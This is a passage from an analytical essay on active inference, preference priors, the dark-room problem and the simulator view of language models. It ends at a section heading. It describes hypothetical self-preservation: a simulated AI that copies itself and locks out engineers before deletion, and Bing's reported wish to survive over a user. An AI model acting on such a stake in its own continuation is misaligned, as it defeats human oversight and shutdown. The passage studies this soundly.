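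Preferences can concern either observations or the hidden states behind them. Da Costa and colleagues define risk over states and treat risk over observations as an approximation to it, while *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns against assuming that the two are interchangeable. The two can differ widely in the warm-room example when the system keeps its original preference for warmth but can also tamper with the thermometer or plan without a working one.

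| Plan | G if it prefers a warm reading | G if it prefers a warm room |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, with a perfect thermometer | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Heat, with a thermometer that reads at random | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Wait, and hold the thermometer over a candle | 0.11 | 1.36 |

For a system that prefers a warm reading, the candle is almost as good as the heater. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asks a similar question in the interview with Kulveit. If a person predicts seeing a cup in their hand, why doesn't looking at a picture of a cup remove the error? Part of the answer must be that the prediction also covers the cup's weight and feel. But the table suggests that it also matters whether the preference is about the world or about the senses, and the general principle of reducing prediction error doesn't determine which it is.

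### Reward by another name

The preference prior does much of the work that reward does in reinforcement learning. To turn one into the other, take the logarithm:

reward of an outcome = ln P(outcome) + any constant

With the original preferences and no constant, warm has a reward of −0.11 and cold has a reward of −2.30. Conversely, a designer can turn a list of rewards into a preference prior by raising e to the power of each reward and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Da Costa and colleagues present reward maximisation as a special case of active inference in which only the expected-preference term remains.

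A related approach, control as inference, also treats choosing actions as a probability problem. According to Millidge and colleagues, most versions add an imaginary yes-or-no event instead of biasing the model of the world towards what the agent wants. The event means that things went well, and it is more likely in states with more reward. The system assumes that the event happened and infers which actions probably led to it.

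All three approaches rank heating above waiting, but they can rank other plans differently. Suppose the room also has a strong heater that is certain to warm it.

| Plan | Chance of warm | Expected reward | Chance that things go well | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heater | 1.0 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary heater | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Wait | 0.2 | −1.86 | 0.26 | 1.36 |

A reward maximiser always picks the strong heater, and control as inference also favours it. Active inference slightly favours the ordinary one because it compares whole distributions, and an 80% chance of warmth is closer to the preferred 90% than a 100% chance is. In effect, the system prefers the room to be cold a tenth of the time. This oddity disappears if the preference is sharp enough. When the preferred probability of warmth is 0.999, the strong heater has a risk of almost 0 and the ordinary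 one a risk of 0.88.

Control as inference can make a system's predictions too optimistic. Once the system assumes that things went well, it assigns a probability of 0.97 to the ordinary heater leaving the room warm, when the true figure is 0.8. Nuijten and colleagues call this problem optimistic inference, and it can lead to bad choices. Suppose the probability that things went well is 0.69 in a warm room, 0.30 in a cool one and 0.01 in a flooded one. One plan is certain to leave the room cool, and another is equally likely to warm it or flood it. The calculation favours the gamble, by 0.35 to 0.30, because it gives most weight to the cases in which the gamble pays off. But the gamble's expected reward is much worse, at −2.49 against −1.20. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that stops the system from assuming good luck, so that the calculation again maximises expected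 reward.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Supporters often present expected free energy as a consequence of the free energy principle, according to which anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were minimising free energy. Millidge and colleagues set out the usual argument. If every part of an organism changes so as to reduce free energy, then so do the parts that determine its plans. An organism that expected to follow plans with high free energy would contradict its own nature, so it must expect to follow plans that minimise free energy in the future. The final step is to treat expected free energy as the right measure of future free energy.

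Millidge and colleagues reject this last step. They take the ordinary formula for variational free energy and average it over the observations that a plan would bring, which gives what they call the free energy of the future:

free energy of the future = average of [ln Q(s|o) − ln P(o, s)]

expected free energy = average of [ln Q(s|plan) − ln P(o, s)]

The formulas for the free energy of the future and expected free energy differ in one term. The free energy of the future, like ordinary free energy, uses what the system would believe after making the observation, while expected free energy uses what it believes beforehand. The difference between the two formulas is exactly the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is in expected free energy "by construction" and does not come from minimising free energy.

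They also say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, since it splits into a term for accuracy and a penalty for changing beliefs. This claim is less certain because it depends on how preferences enter the model. Suppose preferences change only how likely each observation is, and not what the system would infer from it, as in Millidge and colleagues' formula for expected free energy. Then the penalty cancels out, and heating and waiting score 0.54 and 1.86, which are their expected rewards with the sign reversed. A system that minimised this quantity would be indifferent to information for its own sake, not averse to it, but either way it would have no built-in reason to explore.

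Their proposed replacement is the divergence between the system's predicted and desired futures. It keeps the information gain and becomes ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so a system could use one quantity for both perceiving and planning. They do not object to using expected free energy in practice, and they leave open which objective, if any, the free energy principle requires.

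Defenders have tried to derive expected free energy from physics. Da Costa and colleagues consider systems that settle into a stable pattern of states, and treat that pattern as the system's preferences. They derive a family of scores for plans. The scores differ in how heavily they weight ambiguity, and expected free energy is the one that gives it a weight of exactly 1. Millidge and colleagues respond that such a derivation moves the question to why systems should minimise these scores. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes the broader claim that any behaviour consistent with sound physical assumptions about biological agents minimises risk and ambiguity. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also derives the form of expected free energy from a version of the free energy principle that deals with whole paths through time. If these derivations succeed, they show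 that expected free energy follows from the principle together with assumptions about the kind of system involved, which is weaker than showing that it follows from minimising free energy.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries offer the most direct reply. They keep variational free energy as the only objective but add "epistemic priors" to the model, making informative plans and states more probable. Minimising variational free energy then minimises the average expected free energy of the system's plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs. The mathematics works only because they chose the epistemic priors to supply the missing terms. Unusually, these priors also depend on beliefs that the system is still working out. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) notes that this makes the problem circular, so the system has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other.

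A follow-up, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), shows that even this isn't enough for proper planning, which also needs the correction for optimistic inference. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both additions did better than agents that lacked either one. This is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that free energy alone requires them. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats active inference as a problem of predicting future sensations, without using expected free energy.

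Millidge and colleagues therefore seem right that a built-in drive to seek information is an added assumption, though often a useful one. A preference prior can steer a system without that drive. Reward maximisation, control as inference, the free energy of the future and expected free energy all rank heating above waiting, and all reverse the ranking when the preferences for warm and cold are swapped. But each method needs someone or something to supply the preference, and in the warm room example, the 0.9 was simply given.

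## Where the preferred predictions come from

The dark-room problem is an objection to the idea that a system could get goals just from minimising surprise, without being given a preference for something like warmth. Such a system could easily avoid surprise by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, but people and most other animals don't do this.

### Why leave a dark room?

Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that predicting hunger is different from being moved by it, so hunger may not make a system leave the dark room. "I will get more and more hungry, and then die", he writes, in a passage that Sun and Firestone (2020) quote in *The Dark Room Problem*. The system could predict each stage of its own starvation, so its prediction error would stay low throughout.

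Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that surprise depends on the animal's model. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight daytime scenes. Outdoors, where the eight scenes occur equally often, the animal's average surprise is 2.09 nats. In a dark room its input never varies, but each moment of darkness has a surprise of 4.61 nats, so the animal should leave. An animal whose model gives darkness a high probability should stay, and some species do live in caves.

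This answer works only while the animal's model stays the same. If the animal learned from its time in the room and came to give darkness a probability of 99%, each dark moment would have a surprise of only 0.01 and each daytime scene a surprise of 6.68, so the animal should stay in the room.

Friston argues that animals expect food and light because evolution selected those expectations. Animals that expected to sit in dark rooms could survive only if dark rooms could keep them alive. He admits that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where fit animals are the ones that survive.

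In a paper written as a conversation between three researchers who don't end up agreeing, Thornton imagines four camera robots in a football stadium. All are designed to minimise surprise, and all see a patch of pink pixels. The first calculates probabilities from the way light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second considers only the statistics of the image, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third finds untextured patches improbable and wanders off until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Minimising surprise doesn't determine what a robot will do until someone specifies how it calculates probabilities.

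Friston answers that only one model will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that natural selection or a designer would choose it. Clark notes that a wood contains many species, each adapted in its own way, and he doesn't see how the theory could determine which is best. His doubt seems justified. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that what counts as minimum free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. Without them, minimising free energy only fits the agent's beliefs to its environment. The agent favours some outcomes over others only when the modeller has included preferences.

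### Is the expectation a desire?

Sun and Firestone accept that a creature would leave dark rooms if it predicted that it wouldn't linger in them, but they worry that this kind of explanation is too easy. We could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, or give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves without any reward are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that reinforcement explains nothing if it can be used this way to explain any behaviour.

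In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond that a predictive brain must be somewhat optimistic. For example, it continues to expect normal blood sugar during a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. They point out that ordinary psychology has circular explanations too, such as that people do charitable things because they want to be charitable. They consider their theory testable because, once we specify an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term error. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of triviality, but it means the initial expectations don't come from minimising error.

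Sun and Firestone make this point in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's might be a feast with friends. We can't tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what each person wants, so the theory seems to bring desires back under another name. They also imagine a dark room with a nutrient drip and a thermostat set to a comfortable temperature. The room would meet every expectation about the body, yet few people would stay, so the theory would have to add friends and hikes to its list of built-in expectations.

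Another reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that a system that minimises its prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns now improves its later predictions. But as three of them argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that drive to explore is itself built in. Curiosity also doesn't explain why people reread a poem they love, or take a long-awaited trip when they are terminally ill (examples from Sun and Firestone).

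### Predictions that resist evidence

A prediction of a raised arm or a warm room works as a goal only if the system doesn't revise it in response to evidence, at least while acting on it. Klein later argued that this makes it hard to explain how animals learn what to want. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) set out his argument in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist evidence, or going thirsty for a long time would weaken it. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to revise it. We could add an exception for contaminated water, but we would need others for religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on, and nobody could be born with a complete list. The problem is much easier if desires are separate from beliefs, because the person can come to prefer bottled water without changing their other beliefs.

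Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two different theories. In one, the system has a single model of the world that keeps predicting preferred outcomes despite contrary evidence, and Klein's argument applies to it. In the other, which uses expected free energy, the system stores its preference prior separately from its beliefs about how the world works. Suppose such a system prefers to see red but its surroundings are entirely blue. It learns to predict blue but continues to prefer red. Modellers have published standard rules for how evidence changes the system's beliefs, but few rules for how its preferences change. The warm-room system from the previous section is of this second kind.

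In animals, evolution and the need to regulate the body can supply predictions that resist revision. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) discusses a proposal by Allen and Tsakiris, who call such predictions "first priors". The human body has to keep its core temperature between about 36.5°C and 37.5°C. The brain can predict this stable temperature very reliably, and so it gives any deviation a high precision, treating the error as trustworthy and important. Correcting the error then takes priority over other actions.

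Stability can't be the whole explanation, since the darkness of a dark room is also stable. Animals also inherit ways to correct a fall in body temperature, such as shivering. Kiverstein and colleagues recognise that inherited first priors can't explain why some people risk their lives for thrills, and they extend the idea to the habits and skills people acquire. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that predictions can also gain precision through repetition, or from parents and peers. They also suggest that a hunger striker's social expectations can temporarily outweigh the bodily ones.

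### Substitutes in a trained model

A model fitted freely to data has no obvious source of preferred predictions. If a language model in pretraining overestimates how often stories end happily, gradient descent lowers the estimate. It corrects wrong predictions regardless of whether the model would benefit if they came true.

An expectation backed by so much data that new evidence hardly affects it might substitute for a preferred prediction. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a room is warm by counting past readings. After 9 warm readings and 1 cold one, its estimate is 90%, and another 90 cold readings reduce it to 9%. If it starts with 9,000 warm readings and 1,000 cold ones, the same 90 reduce it only to 89%. It could go on expecting warmth for a long time, and if it acted to reduce its prediction errors, it would heat the room. If most of its early readings had been cold, it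 would keep the room cold instead, because the temperature it maintains depends on the data it started with.

A strong expectation is also not enough to create a goal. Sun and Firestone describe a person who is sure they will drink too much on a night out, and who therefore takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If people always acted to fulfill their confident predictions, this person would try to drink too much instead. Likewise, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one.

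Another possible substitute is to stop training. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, but its predictions can still change because they depend on the text it is given. If that text reports that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, the model can predict "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw". Freezing the weights preserves the way the model responds to evidence as well as what it has learned. Even a prediction that never changes, such as one in a printed tide table, isn't a goal unless a mismatch with the world leads to action.

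A 2009 simulation by Friston and others, which Junker and colleagues describe, shows how passive learning could lead to something like a goal. The system first watched a correct sequence of actions without being able to intervene. When the researchers then let it act, it acted to make its observations match what it had learned to expect. This is a real route from prediction to goal-directed behaviour, but it requires more than learning to predict. The researchers had to set the system up to act on its prediction errors, and its earlier expectations had to persist despite what it then sensed. The researchers also determined its goal by choosing the sequence it watched. A language model trained in the same way would have expectations about what documents contain, which need not include anything about its own survival or comfort.

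### Can one state be a belief and a desire?

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. If a room is cold, someone who believes it is warm should change that belief, while someone who wants it to be warm has a reason to change the room. If a goal were also an ordinary prediction, a mismatch with the world would be a reason both to revise it and to change the world.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't both estimate how things are and drive action. In many predictive-processing models, a prediction leads to movement because the brain gives it high precision and gives the evidence against it low precision. Suppose your hand is 30 cm from a mug and you predict that it is at the mug. If the prediction gets 90% of the weight, you will wrongly estimate that your hand is only 3 cm away. If it gets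 10%, your estimate will be 27 cm, which is nearly right, but the prediction will have too little weight to drive the movement.

People can do both. When something disturbs a reaching movement, they notice and correct the error mid-movement, so the brain must represent where the hand is as well as where it should go. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speech. Yon and colleagues also cite studies of addiction, in which people feel strongly compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder similarly feel urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect.

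*Beyond desire?* (Clark, 2020) defends the opposite view, describing desires as webs of prior beliefs, some of which can bring about action. On Junker and colleagues' reading, a desire for coffee is a prediction of what you would observe if you acted to get some. Whether it leads you to act depends on its precision, which can change from moment to moment. Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of a child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics. This works like a goal at first, but when she finds that she is not very good, she revises it, and it works like a belief. They conclude that a state's direction of fit can change over time.

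That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection about reaching, which concerns a belief and a desire that a person has at the same moment. The separate preference prior does answer it, because the system can then represent the hand's position and its preferred position separately. Yon and colleagues themselves suggest that models which plan ahead could restore the distinction between belief and desire. Clark may still be right that the brain represents both as probabilities. In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution, so calling a preference a belief doesn't tell us whether evidence revises it.

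*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* quotes a related objection from the philosophers Arpaly and Schroeder, who hold that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. The paper rejects their argument, but their distinction gives a sensible result for the warm room. If the room turns out cold, a forecast that it would be warm is mistaken, while a preference for warmth is only unsatisfied.

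### Are people predictors too?

The human brain might seem to show that prediction alone can produce goals. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people are predictors in the same sense that language models are. The genome couldn't hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. He says the brain's most powerful learning method is to predict the next sensory input and adjust its connections when the prediction is wrong. AI companies played the same role as evolution when they gave their models a method for learning to predict the next token.

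Alexander argues that we can't tell what a trained system is thinking from how it was trained. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum isn't trying to predict anything. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet a monk can vow celibacy. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude predicts the end of a line of text, it tracks its position with helical shapes in a six-dimensional space, which is nothing like looking up which token usually comes next.

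Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who say that a language model can't think because it is just a next-token predictor. It also has decent support from neuroscience. *Predictive learning*, from the CompCogNeuro website, says there is considerable evidence that the brain's structure is suited to learning from its prediction errors. But Alexander is writing about thought, and to extend his argument to goals, we would need to show that people get their goals from learning to predict. He calls prediction the most powerful of the brain's several learning methods, so goals could come from one of the others.

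Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, accepts much of this picture but denies that it describes the whole brain. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he agrees that the cortex, working with the thalamus, learns by predicting sensory input. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, he says the neocortex runs a general learning and planning algorithm, while older structures beneath it calculate the rewards that direct it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets goals and priorities. On this account, a person learns from experience what food looks like and where to find it, but doesn't learn from sensory prediction that starving is bad.

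Reinforcement learning also uses prediction errors, so finding them in the brain doesn't settle the matter in Alexander's favour. The neuroscientists William Alexander and Joshua Brown (2017) explain in *The Role of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Prediction Error* that an error signal can mean different things in different parts of the brain. It may show that a reward was larger or smaller than expected, or only that something was new or striking. A system can register novelty without preferring any outcome, but an error about reward presupposes that some outcomes already count as better than others.

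A supporter of active inference could describe the steering subsystem as a set of very precise predictions about the body. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends the principle against Byrnes point by point, although it also predicts that active inference will fail as a general theory of agency for other reasons. But whether we call these circuits predictions or rewards, a person inherits them rather than getting them by fitting a model to sensory data. The human case therefore shows that a learner can rely heavily on prediction and have goals when something else supplies its preferences.

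A language model in pretraining has nothing like the steering subsystem, but the people who wrote its training text did have one. To predict what they wrote, the model has to learn how people behave when they are hungry, afraid or ambitious.

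## The simulator view: a model without goals that produces characters with goals

A model that has learned how ambitious or frightened people behave can write as one of them, and the result may look like the work of something with ambitions or fears. *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is the best-known account of how this could happen without the model having any goal. On this view, a language model is a simulator that continues whatever situation the text describes, much as the laws of physics determine how any arrangement of matter changes over time. The goals belong to the people and other agents in the text, characters that janus calls simulacra.

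### Neither agent, oracle nor tool

Before language models worked well, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others expected powerful AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out orders, or a tool that does one specific job. Janus argues that a base model such as GPT-3 is none of these, although it can behave like any of them.

The model continues a question the way documents do, so it isn't an oracle. If people usually get the answer wrong, a good prediction is also wrong. Janus quotes a user who got a correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". The model also isn't built for a particular job or for obeying orders, since documents contain many other things besides these.

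Janus argues against calling the model an agent whose one goal is to predict text well. Such an agent, Janus says, should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Pretraining is consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't reward predictions for their effects, so it rewards none of this. A base model also doesn't favor the agents it writes about. It will write that a villain's plan fails, or end the scene halfway through, if that is how such stories usually go.

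Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities with which one stretch of text leads to the next, which janus calls the simulation objective. A perfect predictor, run repeatedly on its own output, would produce documents statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Janus contrasts this with an image generator trained to fool a second network that was trained to spot fakes. The generator drew anime characters and always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw and its training let it leave them out. A language model in pretraining can't avoid the hard parts of text this way.

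janus thinks that questions about what GPT-3 knows or wants are often really questions about the character it is writing, and uses the comparison with physics to keep the two separate. If a student fails an exam, we draw conclusions about the student's knowledge, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws governed every movement of the pen. Another student may pass under the same laws.

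Janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis from this. Bostrom's original orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. Janus adds that agents can be predicted, so a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any skill level up to its own. A model that predicts chess very well can write the moves of a grandmaster or a beginner. A model can therefore become a better predictor without becoming more goal-directed.

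The thesis assumes that the model has learned to do only what pretraining rewards. Janus states this assumption explicitly and leaves open whether it will hold. The thesis therefore shows that predicting well doesn't require goals, but it can't show that a particular trained network has none.

### Working out who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains how characters with goals could arise from next-token prediction. What people write depends on their beliefs and desires, so a model trained only on text can predict the next word better if it infers those beliefs and desires. Andreas claims that models sometimes do this, at least roughly, and that the inferences then shape the text they generate.

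Suppose a document consists of a manager's emails, and the opening gives a probability of 0.1 that the manager is scheming to take over the company. Then comes a line asking a colleague to hide a meeting from the board. A schemer is five times as likely as an honest manager to write it. By Bayes' rule,

probability of a schemer = (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.36

This changes what the model should predict next. Suppose the next email has a 50% chance of containing a lie if the manager is a schemer and a 2% chance otherwise.

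| Text so far | Probability of a schemer | Probability that the next email contains a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 0.10 | 7% |
| One suspicious line | 0.36 | 19% |
| Two suspicious lines | 0.74 | 37% |

The network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, as long as its predictions shift in roughly this way. A suspicious line counts as evidence about the manager even if the model wrote it, so the model can end up writing a schemer that nobody asked for. But a well-calibrated model wouldn't produce too many schemers overall, because it would write suspicious lines only as often as real managers do. About one text in ten would contain a schemer.

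Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third.

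After the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state 98% of the time. If each token was one statement, and the two sets were equally large with no overlap, perfect inference would be no more accurate, because an author who believes both sets will sometimes write five statements in a row from one of them. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for articles by the first kind of author, it wrote like that author 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since its articles contradicted one another, but it could write like an author who had them.

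The evidence about goals in real models is less direct. Andreas cites a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions, so the additional true answers must have come from what the model had already learned. The results fit the idea that the model was inferring what the author wanted, but a looser association between careful writing and true statements could also explain them.

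### Role play and self-preservation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies these ideas to chatbots. Janus has described the paper as a re-presentation of *Simulators*, so it isn't independent support, but it provides a way to talk about a chatbot's apparent goals without attributing them to the model. A developer can make a simple chatbot by giving a base model a script that introduces a helpful assistant and having the model write the assistant's lines, so the assistant is a role the model plays.

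A model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text goes on, whereas an actor usually settles on a role before the play begins. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions. A person playing fairly thinks of an object at the start, but a chatbot can answer consistently without having chosen one. If you regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

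A character can still meet a demanding test for having a goal. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer, who lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. The lies have little in common except that each helps to sell the car for too much. In Bennett's view, this kind of pattern justifies explaining behaviour by a goal.

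Role play could also explain why some chatbots seem afraid to die. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of speakers who want to live, and of fictional AIs that turn on people to protect themselves. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what such a character would try to save: the computers it runs on, all the conversations in progress, only the current conversation, or a stored copy that someone could restart later. The choice would depend on the idea of itself that the training text had suggested.

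Suppose a base model is continuing a story about an AI that runs a company's servers and learns that engineers will delete it on Friday. The model may well write that the AI copies itself to another machine and locks the engineers out. The AI gains power within the story, but the model gains none. Its weights stay the same, nobody scores the continuation, and it could equally have written that an engineer noticed and shut the AI down. If the story had begun by describing an AI that was tired and looked forward to Friday, the power-seeking would probably have disappeared. Like a murder in a detective story, the power-seeking is evidence about the character who does it, not about the model that writes it.

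### Does one word describe what a network has learned?

Several readers of *Simulators* doubt that training a model to predict text produces a simulator. One commenter argues that next-token prediction is only a training method, and that we have to find out by experiment what kind of system it produces. Another, in a critical review posted under the essay, argues that when a model meets a difficult sum or an obscure geography question, it probably works on the problem directly instead of simulating the person who wrote the text. Human actors also do a lot of thinking that isn't simulation, such as reading about the period a play is set in.

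Defenders reply that the essay is about simulating text, not brains. Each new token is one step of the simulation, and the network supplies the rule for taking that step, by whatever internal means. The reviewer objects that almost any step-by-step system would then count, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One defender answers that you can't give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in his style. Another suggests predicting a base model's output by working out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then expecting the model to write what that process would write next. This rule is a good first approximation, but it fails when the task is beyond the model, such as factoring a very large number.

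*Heads or Tails* (2025) tries to make the idea precise. It proposes that a system simulates something to an observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is a simplified but accurate description of how the system itself works. Researchers could then check particular cases, provided they already have a causal model of what the system is supposed to be simulating.

The defenders seem right about how base models behave. But if "simulator" describes only the text and not the network's inner workings, calling a model a simulator doesn't show that the network has no goals. The reviewer reports that readers have drawn even stronger conclusions, such as that language models can't know what situation they are in, that they can't outperform people, or that larger models will be safe because they will only be more faithful simulations. None of these conclusions follows from the defenders' reading.

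### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that calling models imitators makes them sound too much like the people they imitate. He imagines a web page that lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as "8,051, 83, 97". The writer only has to multiply two primes, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factor 8,051, and with large enough numbers this becomes practically impossible.

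Other kinds of text have the same asymmetry. Scientists write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to predict it. A rapper can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each. People make mistakes without trying, while a model has to predict which mistakes a particular person will make. An actress who could predict a person's mistakes could play that person convincingly without being as error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

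Commenters found two gaps in the argument. First, it shows that the training task is prediction, but the title is a claim about what the models are, which is the confusion that *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against. Second, a task can allow superhuman skill without requiring it. Chess and calculating the digits of pi both allow it, but a program that learns either may stop well short of human level. How a model thinks depends on how it is built and the score it actually reaches, not only on what a perfect score would require.

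Neither criticism refutes a narrower version of the argument, that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model has become as capable as the people who wrote its data. Janus agrees, and the prediction orthogonality thesis already allows a model to be far more capable than its characters. For example, a model that could factor 8,051 should still portray a struggling pupil as unable to.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't refute the distinction between predictive skill and goals, but it makes the simulator view less reassuring. If a model has abilities that none of its characters display, we can't learn everything about it by studying the characters. Those abilities might include searching for outputs that serve some internal objective, and examples of role play can't rule that out.

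### When characters can act

The distinction between a model and its characters offers little protection once the characters can use tools. If the model writing the story about the doomed AI has access to real servers, a line in which the AI copies itself may copy real files. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot". Similarly, a person who sends money to a fraudulent chatbot loses it even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

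This is a valid objection to complacency. By the definition of a goal used here, the model, character and tools together could have one. If the first attempt to copy the files fails and the character tries another machine, the system as a whole is steering towards an outcome. But it still matters whether the goal belongs to the character or the model. Changing the prompt should remove a character's goal, but it would only hide a goal of the model's, which should return in other characters.

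Philosophers disagree about whether characters can have goals. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, the view that their minds emerge as the user and the model try to predict each other. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects the computation for one token with the computation for the next.

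In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) respond that attention provides a much richer connection. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token that follows a 100-token passage draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, and each link carries 128 numbers. This matters for goals because a character can't pursue a plan over several actions unless something preserves the plan. Birch could reply that the same model can recompute all of this from the transcript, but the model can keep using a plan that the transcript doesn't state.

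Beckmann and Butlin also argue that the early simulator view made characters seem too fleeting. Developers now work hard to give a model one stable character. According to the persona selection model, which grew out of janus's view, post-training mostly consists of this.

### Preferences that survive a change of character

The simulator view would be hard to defend if the same preferences appeared in every character a model wrote and the training text didn't explain them. Suppose a saint, a bored clerk and a villain who hates computers all found reasons to keep the model running. The simplest explanation would be that the model was pursuing a goal of its own through all three.

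In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for shared preferences of this kind. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to estimate how much it valued each task. They did this for the model's default assistant and for six characters described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross. The preferences differed considerably. No two sets had a correlation above 0.51, and the correlation between the sadist's and the assistant's was slightly negative (−0.15).

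The characters did share some of the model's internal mechanism for preferences. The researchers trained a probe to read from the model's activity how much the assistant valued a task. When they applied the probe to the sadist, its readings had a correlation of 0.24 with the sadist's preferences, even though the assistant's preferences had a slight negative correlation with them. The researchers then used the probe to find a direction in the model's activity, which they strengthened for one task and weakened for the other. Changing which task they strengthened it for moved the chance that a character would choose the first task between about 5% and 95%, on average across the six characters.

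Gemma therefore seems to have something like a common scale for how attractive an option is, and each character ranks options differently on it. That is compatible with the simulator view, since a novelist can likewise use one understanding of desire to write both a hero and a villain. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear sign of one. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, however, the same kind of steering didn't work, and a probe trained on the assistant gave them almost no information about a sadist created by fine-tuning.

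*More Than Just Style* (2026) found more persistent preferences. The researchers trained models to have particular personalities, then prompted them to adopt the opposite ones. The trained preferences survived in 102 of 138 comparisons. This limits how far the simulator view applies to models after further training. But the researchers had trained these preferences in, so the result doesn't show that learning to predict would create them.

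Gemma had also gone through post-training, but janus's claim is about models trained only to predict. A fairer test would have a base model write many characters with conflicting aims, and compare their choices with those of similar characters in documents the model had never seen. If the model's characters all leaned toward the same outcome more than those in the documents did, the lean would come from the model. It could still be an ordinary prediction error, so the researchers would also have to block the characters' usual routes to that outcome and see whether they found others.

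## How the two accounts differ: outputs that come back as inputs

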